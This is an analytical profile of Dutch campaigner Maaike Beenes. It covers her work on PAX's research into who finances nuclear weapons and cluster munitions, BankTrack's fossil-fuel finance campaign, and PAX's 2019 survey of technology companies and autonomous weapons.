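# Maaike Beenes: career at PAX in humanitarian disarmament

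## Her posts at PAX and BankTrack

Maaike Beenes is a Dutch campaigner and researcher who has studied where banks and other investors put their money and pressed them to invest elsewhere. At PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, she worked on the financing of nuclear weapons and cluster munitions (bombs and shells that scatter many smaller explosives). At BankTrack, which campaigns on what commercial banks finance, she worked on coal, oil and gas. She was with PAX by mid-2017, was writing for BankTrack by March 2021, and held her BankTrack post until September 2023.

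Beenes's place in the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input once activated, rests mainly on "Don't be evil?", a 2019 PAX survey she co-wrote on technology companies and their possible part in such weapons. Most of the debate concerns states and a treaty they might sign, whereas the survey covers companies whose products could end up in the weapons. In earlier research, she had asked banks and pension funds much the same sort of question.

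### Humanitarian disarmament

The PAX programme she worked for is named after humanitarian disarmament, an approach to arms control. Docherty, Rafferty and Zwijnenburg (2019), in *Humanitarian Disarmament*, define it as the effort to prevent and remedy human and environmental harm from arms by establishing and implementing norms. They put the security of individuals ahead of that of states.

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty illustrates the difference. Cold War arms control mostly limited how many missiles each of two powers could keep, in the hope of a stable balance. The campaigners against anti-personnel mines objected to the weapon's effects. A mine stays in the ground for years after the fighting ends, and it explodes under a farmer or a child as readily as under a soldier. Reducing the number of mines would not meet that objection, so the treaty bans their use, production, stockpiling and transfer.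 It also requires each member state to destroy its stocks within four years and clear its mined land within ten, though a state can ask for more time to clear. States able to help survivors must do so.

The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty, which is the obvious objection to it. Its defenders reply that a norm also influences those who have not accepted it, because a company that makes a weapon most states have outlawed will find the business hard to defend, especially to its bank. Beenes's work at PAX depended a good deal on this being true.

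### PAX, ICAN and Stop Killer Robots

PAX grew out of two Dutch peace movements, the Interchurch Peace Council (IKV) and Pax Christi, and for a time used both names. According to PAX, Miriam Struyk created its humanitarian disarmament department and led it for ten years. The organisation takes part in several campaigns against weapons. James Madison University lists it under the name of the Dutch campaign to ban landmines. PAX's *A just peace for a fragile world* describes the organisation as "a leading member" of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), the coalition that won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize. ICAN had campaigned for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, or nuclear ban treaty, which states agreed that year.

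PAX first wrote about autonomous weapons in 2011, according to its *Killer Robots*. It then helped to set up Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that formed in 2012 and launched in public the following year. The coalition wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. PAX's standard for that treaty is meaningful human control, which requires people to keep real control over the use of force. Struyk sat on the campaign's board by November 2013, according to *Robotisering van het leger een reëel gevaar* (Struyk and Ekelhof, 2013), a Dutch article on the dangers of robotic armies. Stop Killer Robots now has more than 270 member organisations in over 70 countries, and since January 2025 it has run from Geneva, according to Genève internationale.

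People move between these campaigns. Futurism's *Meet the People Fighting Back Against Militarized Killer Robots* describes how Jody Williams and Mary Wareham went from the landmine ban to autonomous weapons. Wareham coordinated Stop Killer Robots from 2012 until March 2021, according to Human Rights Watch's *Mary Wareham*. Elizabeth Minor worked on the nuclear ban treaty before she joined Stop Killer Robots in August 2025 as its head of policy. Beenes made a less usual move, leaving weapons work but continuing to use the same method.

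### At PAX

The fullest account of her work at PAX is a short, undated author biography on the website of Don't Bank on the Bomb, a PAX project on who finances nuclear weapons. According to the biography, she worked for the humanitarian disarmament programme and researched financial institutions' investments in makers of "controversial weapons", chiefly nuclear weapons and cluster munitions. She co-wrote two PAX reports on the subject, *Don't Bank on the Bomb* and *Worldwide Investments in Cluster Munitions*. She also worked with campaigners in other countries to hold banks to account for what the reports found, and took part in the nuclear ban treaty negotiations for PAX and ICAN.

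The biography doesn't include Beenes's job title, education or starting date, but posts on the same website help narrow down when she started. One post under her name dates from the negotiations on the nuclear ban treaty, which states held in New York in March, June and July 2017. She had therefore joined PAX by July 2017 at the latest, and may well have been there for some time. Another of her posts went up on 11 December 2017, the day after ICAN received its Nobel prize in Oslo.

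The biography does not mention autonomous weapons. Alice Beck was PAX's project officer for that subject, according to Clingendael Spectator's *Alice Beck*. She presented PAX's case about technology companies to Dutch readers in *Don't Be Evil*, an opinion article published in Clingendael Spectator on 25 September 2019. Beenes probably joined the 2019 survey because she knew how to research companies and their policies, not as a specialist in the weapons, though this is not stated explicitly in any source.

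### At BankTrack

A group of civil society organisations founded BankTrack in October 2003 in a run-down youth hostel in the Dutch village of Bakkum, as its director Johan Frijns recalls in the foreword to Brightwell's *Annual Report 2023* (2024). In 2022, when Beenes led its climate campaign, BankTrack had ten staff, seven interns and an income of just under €600,000.

The earliest trace of her at BankTrack is the *Annual Report 2020* by Frijns, Termorshuizen and colleagues, which lists her as third author. BankTrack's *Our annual reports* dates its publication to 22 March 2021. She had presumably joined by then, so she left PAX between the 2019 survey and the spring of 2021.

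On 23 September 2021, BankTrack's *Fossil Banks No Thanks demands banks commit to end fossil fuel finance* (2021) gave Beenes's title as "Fossil Banks No Thanks coordinator". On 9 November, BankTrack's *Climate groups call out banks lobbying for watered down Net Zero Commitments* (2021) listed her as "Climate coordinator" and one of two press contacts. By the end of March 2022, Sierra Club (2022) was quoting her as "Campaign lead Banks and Climate". The first two titles may well describe the same job. The third fits a reorganisation described in BankTrack's *Annual Report 2022*. In January of that year, the organisation took on a new mission and regrouped its staff into campaigns on climate, nature, human rights and pandemics, most of them under a "campaign lead". Beenes kept that title until September 2023, according to Brightwell.

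Fossil Banks No Thanks was both a website and a coalition. BankTrack launched it on 17 May 2021 with the backing of 50 organisations from 19 countries, according to BankTrack's *New Fossil Banks No Thanks platform launched today* (2021). Campaigners could use the site to look up how much a bank had lent to fossil fuel companies, what its policies ruled out, when its shareholders next met and who else was campaigning on it. By September, more than 210 organisations from 39 countries supported the coalition's demands, which BankTrack and its partners sent in an open letter to the chief executives of the world's 60 largest banks. According to the campaigners, those banks had provided over $3.8 trillion to the fossil fuel industry between 2016 and 2020.

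In the letter, banks were asked to immediately stop all finance for new fossil fuel projects and for any company still expanding its production. They were also asked to publish plans for phasing out their remaining fossil fuel finance in line with a 1.5°C warming limit, to require such plans from existing clients, and to halve the climate impact of their financing by 2030 without relying on offsets. In the BankTrack release, Beenes said finance for new fossil fuels had to end "Not in 2050, not in 2030, but now!" She complained that banks had talked a great deal about net zero in the long term but had done very little in the short term.

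Six weeks later, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that HSBC had coordinated an attempt by 12 banks to loosen the rules of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a voluntary group whose members promise to cut the emissions they finance to net zero by 2050. The proposals would have removed the list of sectors that banks had to cover first and delayed until 2025 or 2030 some targets that the rules required within 18 months of joining. HSBC denied that it had lobbied to weaken the alliance and that the banks' letter reflected its own position. Beenes told BankTrack that 18 months was already generous, and that banks kept launching voluntary schemes that brought them good publicity while putting off action for as long as possible.

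The climate campaign used the method PAX had used on weapons makers. Researchers trace the loans that banks make to a list of companies, and the share and bond issues they arrange for them, and publish the totals under each bank's name. They also look for gaps in the bank's exclusion policy, its published rule against financing a given kind of company, and raise both the totals and the gaps with the bank. In 2022, BankTrack staff held 78 meetings with 34 banks and went to ten annual general meetings. At the Glasgow climate summit the year before, Fossil Banks No Thanks campaigners had taken wrecking balls to the Japanese banks, according to BankTrack (2021). Frijns explains in his foreword that commercial banks need a different approach from public development banks, because campaigners have to talk to shareholders about risk, reputation and profit rather than to governments about poverty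 and justice. The climate campaign had no treaty banning oil to draw on, whereas PAX had treaties banning cluster munitions and, for the states that have joined, nuclear weapons.

In a 2022 interview with S&P Global, Beenes argued that investors were having a "clear impact". She gave Barclays and HSBC as examples, since both had issued new climate policies after facing shareholder resolutions. In 2021, Barclays' financing of oil, gas and coal companies fell by 30.1% to $19.6 billion, and HSBC's fell by 26.8% to $18.0 billion. The timing of the policies supports her argument. The fall in financing is weaker evidence, because it also depended on how much oil companies wanted to borrow that year, and the 60 largest banks together still provided $742 billion.

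The changes in bank policy during her time as campaign lead are easier to identify. In 2022 ING, Santander, BBVA and HSBC drew up rules against direct finance for new oil extraction projects, and in some cases for gas. BankTrack praised them as first movers but pointed out a large gap in the rules, since a bank that will not finance a new oil field can still lend to the company drilling it. In the same year the number of banks publicly refusing to finance the East African Crude Oil Pipeline, a project of the French company TotalEnergies, rose from 11 to 24. By the end of 2023 it was 27, and the project had still not secured its financing. A broad coalition ran the campaign against the pipeline, and no source separates Beenes's or BankTrack's contribution from the rest.

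### After September 2023

Diogo Silva took over her post at BankTrack in January 2024 and still led the climate campaign in November 2026. By then, BankTrack no longer listed Beenes among its staff. No dated source found in English or Dutch shows her returning to PAX after that, or leading its work on humanitarian disarmament or autonomous weapons. There is no good evidence that she held such a post or coordinated PAX's part in Stop Killer Robots.

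PAX has had other people in those roles. In March 2026 it listed Daan Kayser as its project leader for autonomous weapons. Roos Boer delivered a statement for Stop Killer Robots at the United Nations talks in Geneva on 3 September 2025, according to PAX's *Machines should not decide on life and death*, which calls Boer a PAX employee but gives no title. Foundation Max van der Stoel's *Peace & Defence (I)*, an undated interview, describes Cor Oudes as humanitarian disarmament project manager. Arab Reform Initiative's *Wim Zwijnenburg*, a biography from 2023 or later, also calls Zwijnenburg project leader for humanitarian disarmament, so the title does not necessarily mean that one person runs the whole programme. Frank Slijper, who leads PAX's project on the arms trade, was the PAX guest on the podcast Technology Pill in the spring of 2026 for an episode on military AI, *War Machines feat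 Stop Killer Robots and PAX* (2026). Maaike Verbruggen, who also researches autonomous weapons, is a different person from Maaike Beenes.

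## Research on who finances nuclear weapons and cluster munitions

ICAN published the first Don't Bank on the Bomb report in March 2012, and PAX has written the series since 2013. According to the credits on its website, Beenes became a principal author in November 2015, together with Susi Snyder and Wilbert van der Zeijden, so she was at PAX well before the treaty negotiations of 2017. The same three wrote the December 2016 edition, and Beenes and Snyder wrote the March 2018 edition. In October 2019 Beenes alone wrote "Beyond the Bomb", about institutions that limit or refuse investment in nuclear weapons.

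Beenes did the research with others. Three of the five researchers on the 2018 edition worked for Profundo, a Dutch consultancy that traces corporate finance for campaign groups.

In a conference talk in early 2019 on PAX's *Don't Bank on the Bomb*, Beenes explained why the project targets banks. Arms companies seldom wanted to discuss their nuclear work with campaigners. Banks were easier to influence because they depend on ordinary customers and worry about their reputation. She said her background was in international relations and political science, and listed nuclear disarmament, cluster munitions and autonomous weapons among her subjects at PAX.

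### How the method works

*Don't Bank on the Bomb* (Beenes and Snyder, 2018) began by identifying 20 companies involved in nuclear weapons. It included companies that directly developed, tested, produced, maintained or traded technology for nuclear warheads, or for missiles and other delivery systems made specifically for them. It did not count work on submarines or bombers. Beenes and Snyder acknowledged that any definition has grey areas and said they wanted one they could apply consistently. Because they needed companies financed by private investors, they also excluded state-owned industries, which meant leaving out nearly all nuclear weapons work in Russia, China, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

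For each company, the researchers then searched annual reports, stock exchange filings and financial databases for institutions that owned its shares or bonds, lent it money, or underwrote its new shares and bonds, helping to sell them to investors. They listed a shareholder or bondholder only if it owned at least 0.5% of the company's outstanding shares or bonds, because a threshold of 0.1% would have brought in nearly 3,000 institutions, most of them with tiny stakes.

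The researchers counted loans and underwriting from between January 2014 and October 2017, as well as older loans that were still open in that period. For example, Boeing obtained a $4.6 billion credit line in November 2011, half of which ended in November 2012 and half in November 2016. The researchers counted only the second half, worth $2.3 billion.

Added up under each parent company's name, the shares and credit came to $525 billion from 329 institutions in 24 countries. This total does not measure spending on nuclear weapons. A loan to Boeing, for example, counts in full even though Boeing also makes airliners. Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Methodology*, which describes the later editions, defends this on the ground that even money earmarked for something else frees other funds for the company to use as it likes. That is a decent reason for avoiding the whole company, but not for treating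 the total as nuclear spending. The figure also combines shares held at one moment with nearly four years of credit, some of which the companies may never have drawn.

The reports also grade the institutions' exclusion policies. To be graded in 2018, an institution needed a public policy in English and had to answer a questionnaire. It could then earn four stars:

- one for excluding every nuclear weapon company, wherever it is based and whichever country it works for;
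- one for covering every relevant activity, from development to maintenance;
- one for applying the policy to all the institution's products, including index funds and money it manages for others;
- one if the researchers found no investments in the listed companies.

Institutions with all four went into a "Hall of Fame", and those with fewer became "Runners-Up". A "Hall of Shame" listed the investors. A bank with a weak policy could appear both as a Runner-Up and in the Hall of Shame.

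According to the 2018 table, BNP Paribas, a French bank, financed 15 of the 20 companies, in amounts between $14 million and almost $2 billion, for a total of $8.6 billion. In an article about the bank, Snyder highlighted $1.1 billion for Bechtel, which helps manage American nuclear weapons laboratories, and $131 million for BAE Systems.

BNP Paribas had a policy against financing nuclear weapon makers, but it exempted companies that worked only on the arsenals of NATO members. The bank lost the first star because this exemption covered 19 of the 20 companies. It earned the second because its definition of nuclear weapon work was broad enough. According to Don't Bank on the Bomb's *BNP Paribas*, it lost the third because the policy applied only to new clients and new agreements, and left out index funds and money managed for others. It lost the fourth because of the $8.6 billion.

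In September 2018, campaigners in almost 20 countries protested against the bank. According to Pressenza, they wanted it to publish its secret list of excluded companies, base its policy on the nuclear ban treaty, extend the policy to all its products and sell its existing holdings. A year later it still had one star. The latest edition, *Investing in the Arms Race* (Muñoz and Snyder, 2026), still lists it among the ten largest lenders and underwriters, with $9.7 billion, down from $11.4 billion the year before.

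### Beyond the Bomb

Beenes's own report dealt only with policies. *Beyond the bomb*, a summary of it by the campaign Don't Bank on the Bomb, counts 77 institutions that restricted investment in nuclear weapon makers, 14 more than in 2018. Of these, 36 were in the Hall of Fame and 41 were Runners-Up. Nine institutions entered the Hall of Fame from outside the list, among them the Dutch pension fund ABP. Five Runners-Up moved up to the Hall of Fame because the researchers no longer found investments in nuclear weapon makers, and the Swedish pension fund AP7 moved down because they found some. Deutsche Bank was a new Runner-Up.

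Eleven of the 14 additional entries were new institutions. The other three appeared because the 2018 report treated four Swedish state pension funds, AP1 to AP4, as one entry, while the 2019 report listed each separately. ABP and its asset manager APG also count as two entries, though ABP owns 92% of APG.

Beenes argued that excluding nuclear weapons was becoming normal in finance. The number of institutions listed for their policies on nuclear weapons had grown from 35 in 2014 to 54 in 2016 and 77 in 2019, and she expected more once the ban treaty entered into force. She also argued that investing is not neutral. In her view, investors choose a company after looking at its plans, so a public refusal to invest marks the product as unacceptable. She counted even a one-star policy as support for her argument, since it meant that the bank regarded nuclear weapons as at least controversial.

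Her forecast proved correct. Snyder's follow-up report profiled 101 policies, according to ICAN's *New report 101 financial institutions have restricted investments in nuclear weapons*, and the one after it had 109, according to ICAN's *Investors reject nuclear weapons*. It is less certain whether this growth amounts to a norm. PAX found institutions through recommendations, so the list grew partly because PAX had searched for longer. Judging by the dollar signs in Beenes's table, 27 of the 41 Runners-Up were still investing in at least one of the companies. They included KBC, Belgium's largest bank, which had gone from no stars to two in a year.

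### The nuclear ban treaty and ABP

Many of the weaker policies relied on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five nuclear-armed states: the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain. A bank could exclude a company making missiles for India and still finance one making them for France. In her 2019 talk, Beenes said the ban treaty was changing this, because it treats all nuclear weapons alike and banks like to have a treaty to cite.

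Her role in bringing about that treaty is hard to establish. Her biography at Don't Bank on the Bomb gives no details, but a post under her name announced a side event on the project's research during the talks. Campaigners use such events to brief diplomats and press them on the wording, but have no vote themselves. The final text does not mention financing. It forbids members to assist anyone in making nuclear weapons, which campaigners interpret as covering investment.

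Beenes's most detailed example was ABP, which manages the pensions of Dutch government and education staff. PAX had been pressing the fund for years. In 2015 it accused ABP of having nearly €1 billion invested in companies with some role in making nuclear weapons, according to the pensions magazine IPE. In a 2014 survey for the Dutch television programme EenVandaag, more than 60% of the fund's members objected to such investments. ABP replied that it had not set out to invest in nuclear weapons and had, for instance, invested in an American aircraft maker that also did nuclear work.

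On 11 January 2018, six months after states adopted the ban treaty, ABP announced that it would sell its tobacco and nuclear weapon holdings, together worth €3.3 billion, within a year. Wallis (2018), in *Largest Dutch pension fund to divest $1 Billion from nuclear weapons companies*, put the nuclear part at about a billion dollars. Beenes and Snyder listed only $104 million of ABP investments, in two companies. The 0.5% threshold probably explains most of the gap, because a large, diversified fund can invest a large sum in total while owning only a small share of each company.

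Erik van Houwelingen, who chaired ABP's investment policy committee, called the holdings a long-standing dilemma and cited "changes in society, also at an international level", according to The Irish Times' *Europe's largest pension fund to drop tobacco and nuclear weapons investments* (2018). The fund had also adopted a new test. It would exclude a product if

- the product is by its nature harmful to people;
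- ABP cannot change that as a shareholder;
- nothing bad would follow if the product ceased to exist;
- a treaty aims to get rid of it.

Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Nuclear weapon exclusions, a smart business choice* points out that the ban treaty met the last condition. ABP did not have to act, since the treaty was not yet in force and the Netherlands had not joined it. The third condition is disputable, because NATO governments hold that nuclear weapons prevent wars, and on that view their disappearance might have major consequences.

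PAX likely had some influence on ABP's nuclear weapons decision, since it had spent years working on both the ban treaty and the fund. According to Don't Bank on the Bomb's *ABP (the Netherlands)* (2020), ABP called the treaty a key factor. But the decision was part of a wider review. ABP consulted its members, employers and interest groups, and university medical centres had been pushing it to drop tobacco. Beenes posted the campaign's announcement of the decision, and the questionnaires for ABP and KBC are on the website under her name, so she probably dealt with their policies directly.

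ABP confirmed in January 2019 that it had sold all its investments in makers of nuclear weapons. Such companies were still on its exclusion list in 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *Europe's largest pension fund expands ESG investment rules* (2024), the latest dated evidence.

### Cluster munitions

Beenes did similar work on cluster munitions, which most states had already banned. The Convention on Cluster Munitions dates from 2008, and by late 2018 it had 120 signatories and members. *Worldwide Investments in cluster munitions* (Beenes and Uiterwaal, 2018) was the ninth and last edition of a report that PAX and the Belgian group FairFin had started in 2009. Michel Uiterwaal led PAX's project on these weapons.

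The report's long list included every company with any turnover from cluster munitions or their key components, unless the company had publicly promised to stop within 12 months. The report then excluded companies with no traceable private finance, which left seven in Brazil, China, India and South Korea. Between January 2015 and April 2018, 88 institutions invested $8.7 billion in these seven companies.

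The previous edition had listed 166 institutions and $31 billion. Beenes and Uiterwaal explained that the fall came largely from removing two American companies, Textron and Orbital ATK, which had declared that they no longer made the weapons. Investors in these companies could therefore leave the list without selling their shares. PAX's *New report shows divestment from cluster bombs works* (2018) nonetheless presents the fall as good news.

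The convention does not explicitly mention investment either, but it forbids members to assist in production. Beenes and Uiterwaal counted 11 states that had passed laws against at least some kinds of investment in producers, and another 35 that had declared that they read the convention as forbidding it. Only seven of the 88 investors were based in member states, which Beenes and Uiterwaal took as a sign that the convention works. They may well be right, but all seven producers came from countries outside the convention, and investors tend to buy shares at home, so one would expect most of the investors to be based outside it in any case.

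### The totals in later editions

The two latest editions of Don't Bank on the Bomb appeared in February 2025 and April 2026, years after Beenes left PAX. Alejandra Muñoz was the principal author of the 2026 edition, and Snyder contributed. The findings in both editions show how the method developed after Beenes left and are not evidence of her work.

| Edition | Companies | Institutions | Money counted | Nuclear-armed submarines |
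|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 20 | 329 | $525 billion, all types together | left out |
| 2025 | 24 | 260 | $514 billion in shares and bonds; $270 billion in loans and underwriting | included |
| 2026 | 25 | 301 | $709 billion in shares and bonds; $300 billion in loans and underwriting | included |

PAX's *Don't Bank on the Bomb 2026* (2026) gives the previous number of institutions as 206. That must be a mistake for 260, the figure in the 2026 report itself and in Progressive Hub's *260 profiteers from the nuclear weapons industry*, which describes the 2025 report.

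The totals in the table nearly double from 2018, but they do not reliably measure growth in investment, because the list of companies changed and in 2023 PAX began to count the building and maintenance of nuclear-armed submarines. Rising share prices also increase the value of shareholdings without any new purchases. Shareholdings account for $189 billion of the increase between the last two editions. Because another investor must buy every share that a fund sells, this part of the total would hardly fall even if the campaign persuaded hundreds of funds to sell, unless share prices fell too.

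Loans and underwriting are a better test, because a bank can refuse them. They grew by $30 billion, nearly all of it in underwriting.

### Does divestment change what companies do?

Beenes and Uiterwaal wrote that cutting off funding had "proven an effective way to halt production" of cluster munitions. They cited Textron and Orbital ATK, whose decisions to stop they attributed "at least partly" to pressure from the financial sector. Orbital ATK also said that the weapons "have no place in the arsenal of modern armies", as the Cluster Munition Coalition (2018) reported.

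Textron, by contrast, blamed falling orders and the difficulty of getting American approval for sales abroad when it announced in 2016 that it would stop making cluster munitions. Earlier that year the United States had held up deliveries to Saudi Arabia, which had used the company's bombs in Yemen. Investors may have made the decision easier, but the loss of customers would probably have been enough. The stigma attached to the weapons may still have mattered if it influenced governments more than shareholders.

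Critics of divestment usually object that somebody else buys the shares. The company was paid when it issued them, so it loses nothing when they change hands. Campaigners reply that if enough investors stay away, the share price falls and the company must offer a higher return to raise new money.

Economists who have looked for this effect have found little of it. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999) found that the boycott of apartheid South Africa had hardly any detectable effect on the value of the companies involved. In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2021) calculated that divestment changes the cost of capital too little to affect what companies decide to build. They advise investors to keep their shares and use their votes. ABP's test addresses this advice, since it excludes only products that a shareholder cannot make harmless.

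The campaign's financial arguments are also in some tension with each other. ABP found that excluding nuclear weapons and tobacco had improved its balance of risk and return, though over a short period. But if divestment makes shares cheaper, whoever still buys them should earn more in the long run, so an investor can hardly expect to keep profiting from a divestment that punishes the company.

Beenes put more weight on stigma. In June 2019 she argued that each customer who asks a bank about its nuclear weapons investments makes them riskier to keep, according to Human Wrongs Watch's *These Are the Banks and Financial Institutions Investing $748 Billion in Nuclear* (2019). In her talk she called divestment one tool among several and "not a fix all solution". This more modest claim is easier to defend. ABP and KBC did change their policies, and ABP cited a treaty its own government had refused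 to sign.

Influencing manufacturers through their investors is much harder for nuclear weapons than it was for cluster munitions. Textron could give up a minor product that few governments still wanted. Honeywell has nuclear weapon contracts potentially worth $75 billion or more, and its customer is the American government, which is not much concerned with the views of Dutch pension funds. The list of companies changed in 2026 because of a corporate spin-off and a new contract to run a warhead plant.

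Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European investors have also been told that they have a duty to pay for rearmament. Muñoz and Snyder describe a concerted push by governments and arms makers to bring more private money into defence. They found that many institutions have kept their nuclear exclusions, but some announced changes in the past year. Muñoz and Snyder reply that the consequences of using a nuclear weapon are as unacceptable as before.

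A fund can in principle refuse nuclear weapons and still pay for air defence, but the method makes this difficult because it requires investors to exclude whole companies. The list includes Airbus, BAE Systems, Leonardo and Thales, which also supply Europe with conventional weapons. A fund that finances their other work cannot keep its place in the Hall of Fame.

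## The 2019 technology survey and the campaign against autonomous weapons

PAX published "Don't be evil?" in August 2019. Frank Slijper, the lead author, wrote it with Alice Beck, Daan Kayser and Beenes. The title is an old Google motto. The report was the second of four in the Reprogramming War project, which covered states, technology companies, arms makers, and universities and research institutes.

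Beenes had a smaller part in this project than in PAX's nuclear weapons research. Slijper, Beck and Kayser (2019) wrote the first report without her. Slijper alone wrote *Slippery Slope* (2019), the report on arms makers, but thanks her in it. Her colleagues also presented the technology survey in public. PAX's press release, *Major Tech Companies may be putting world at risk from Killer Robots*, quotes Slijper and Kayser, and Kayser wrote the Clingendael Spectator article with Beck. Beenes listed autonomous weapons among her subjects in 2019, but no interview, article or statement found gives her own views on them. The arguments on record are those of PAX and Stop Killer Robots.

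### How PAX graded the companies

PAX chose 50 companies in 12 countries. They worked on hardware, AI software, pattern recognition, drones and drone swarms, or ground robots, and some were technology giants with a hand in several of these. Each received a short questionnaire about its activities and policies relating to autonomous weapons. PAX combined the replies with published material and asked three questions about each company:

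1. Is it developing technology that could be relevant to autonomous weapons?
2. Does it work on relevant military projects?
3. Has it committed itself not to contribute to such weapons?

Seven companies showed "best practice" because they had clearly committed to keeping their technology out of autonomous weapons. They included Google, the Japanese group SoftBank, the British company Animal Dynamics, the Russian company VisionLabs and General Robotics. Another 21, including Amazon, Microsoft and Intel, were of "high concern" because they developed relevant technology, worked on military projects and had made no such commitment. *Few Tech Firms Limit Autonomous Weapons* (Klare, 2019) reports that the other 22, among them Apple, Facebook and IBM, were of "medium concern".

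PAX had picked the companies for working on relevant technology, so the first question can't have separated them much. The grades depended mainly on the other two questions.

Google did well in the survey, although it had come closer to targeting work than most. It had worked on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to interpret video images and could provide a basis for automatic targeting. In April 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter asking it to stop. In June Google decided not to renew the contract and promised to keep its AI out of weapons and anything else meant mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It told PAX that it had since set up a formal review of new projects and deals and carried out more than 100 reviews.

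Amazon and Microsoft worked on recognition software, drones and cloud computing. Both were bidding for JEDI, a $10 billion contract to supply the Pentagon's cloud infrastructure. Microsoft also had a $480 million contract to supply the US Army with 100,000 augmented-reality headsets for training and combat. Microsoft staff protested against the headset contract in a letter. In Clingendael Spectator, Kayser and Beck argued that without clear policies on how their technology may be used, both companies risked contributing to autonomous weapons.

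None of these contracts was for a weapon that selects its own targets. Google stood out for its written commitment, and the grades are best read as a ranking of policies. The publicity went further. In the press release, Slijper asked why Amazon and Microsoft were "not denying" that they were developing autonomous weapons, but a company may ignore a campaigner's questionnaire for other reasons, such as legal advice. The release's subheading also said that Google and IBM "aren't building" such weapons, although PAX had put IBM in the middle group. In *Amazon, Microsoft, 'putting world at risk of killer AI'*, Ahmed (2019) reported for the news agency AFP that the companies were putting the world at risk "through killer robot development", which the survey had not shown.

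### Replies and silence

PAX had firmer evidence for its investor research than for the technology survey. A loan to Boeing appears in a financial database even if the bank doesn't answer letters. No database records how a company's image-recognition software is eventually used, so PAX had to rely heavily on public statements and companies' replies for the survey.

Slijper explains how companies' replies affected their grades in the later survey of 50 arms makers. A company not known to work on relevant technology was rated of medium concern if it did not reply. A company that did work on it was rated of high concern if it gave no meaningful reply, and of medium concern or better if it explained how it kept people in control. Klare's description of the technology survey suggests that failing to reply counted against companies there too.

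This is defensible as a campaign method because it gives companies a reason to answer and puts the burden of explanation on those who know most about the product. However, the grade also partly measures how a company deals with campaigners. Of the 50 arms makers, 30 were of high concern, 16 were of medium concern and four showed best practice, but some of the gap between the two industries may reflect which companies replied.

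The replies were hard to check. VisionLabs said that its contracts prohibited military use and that it monitored what its partners built. SoftBank, which then owned the robot maker Boston Dynamics, said it had no weapons business and did not intend to develop technology for military purposes. PAX could compare such statements with published information but could not inspect the contracts.

PAX's definition of autonomous weapons added to the difficulty. PAX defines them as weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, so a company that says people control its weapons is also saying that it does not make autonomous ones. The French arms maker Thales told PAX it was working on AI "where humans always remain in control". That could mean that an operator approves every shot, or only that someone can switch the system off.

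In addition to a public promise, PAX wanted companies to submit new projects to an ethics committee, assess the possible uses of everything they developed, and let employees discuss their concerns openly. It also asked them to state in contracts, especially those with defence ministries and arms makers, that their technology may not be used in autonomous weapons. More than 240 companies and organisations had by then signed a separate pledge never to develop, produce or use such weapons.

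Alex Caccia, the chief executive of Animal Dynamics, one of the companies in the best group, told PAX that the company would not weaponise its products, according to PAX's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and the tech sector*. Caccia thought that such promises would not be enough. He considered it futile to try to halt the development of autonomy, but called legislation against its harmful uses "an urgent and necessary matter".

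### What happened to the pledges

Google dropped its pledge in February 2025 by removing the list of uses it would not pursue, including weapons, from its AI principles. Senior executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis wrote in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security. Google still promises human oversight and respect for international law in the new principles. But they omit the sentence that PAX had quoted as an example to the industry, and without a similar commitment, Google would no longer meet the standard for best practice.

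Google's withdrawal in 2018 had not ended Project Maven either. Palantir, one of the companies that had not answered PAX's questions about their position, became a main supplier. This resembles the objection to divestment that somebody else will buy the shares. The objection is a little weaker here, because few companies can do such work and one company's refusal may cause real delay.

In a 2026 dispute, Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, asked the Pentagon for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to keep these limits. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals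 court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling against it still stood in mid-November.

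Anthropic had asked for something close to the contract clause that PAX recommended in 2019. The survey had concentrated on companies that set no limits on the use of their technology, and it offered less help to a company whose most powerful customer opposes its limits. Campaigners can fairly cite the dispute as an argument for a treaty, since a treaty would bind the customer too, but only if the customer's government joined.

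### What PAX and Stop Killer Robots want

PAX wants a treaty that would prohibit fully autonomous weapons and regulate other autonomous weapons so that their use stays within legal and ethical norms. Stop Killer Robots takes a similar position, but also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. PAX accepts some military uses of AI, such as autonomous take-off, navigation and refuelling of aircraft.

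Meaningful human control is the test that connects the two parts. The Mini Harpy, a weapon in Slijper's report, helps to explain it. Made by Israel Aerospace Industries, it is a loitering munition, a small flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. It has a range of 100 kilometres and can fly for two hours. If it attacked without further approval, the person who launched it would have chosen to use force without knowing exactly what it would hit, when, or who would be nearby. Rules could restrict the kinds of target, the area and the time, or require an operator to confirm the attack.

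The line is not always obvious. The Turkish company STM said that its Kargu drone could "autonomously fire-and-forget" once someone had entered the target's coordinates, so a person had at least chosen the place. The Canadian company AerialX made the DroneBullet, a small drone that can identify, track and ram another drone by itself. Few people would mind if it destroyed only drones, but Kayser and Beck pointed out that the same technology might work with a different library of targets, and that AerialX was already adapting the weapon to carry a warhead.

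PAX's *Waarom een verdrag voor autonome wapens noodzakelijk is* (2023), a policy brief for Dutch readers, argues that a treaty would serve the security of the Netherlands as well as its values. Slijper's security argument is that autonomous weapons need no rare materials, so they could become cheap and spread to many states, and then to criminals and terrorists. Because the weapons need no operators, a few people could launch a very large number. Slijper, citing the computer scientist Stuart Russell, compares this reasoning with the argument that helped persuade President Nixon to give up American biological weapons.

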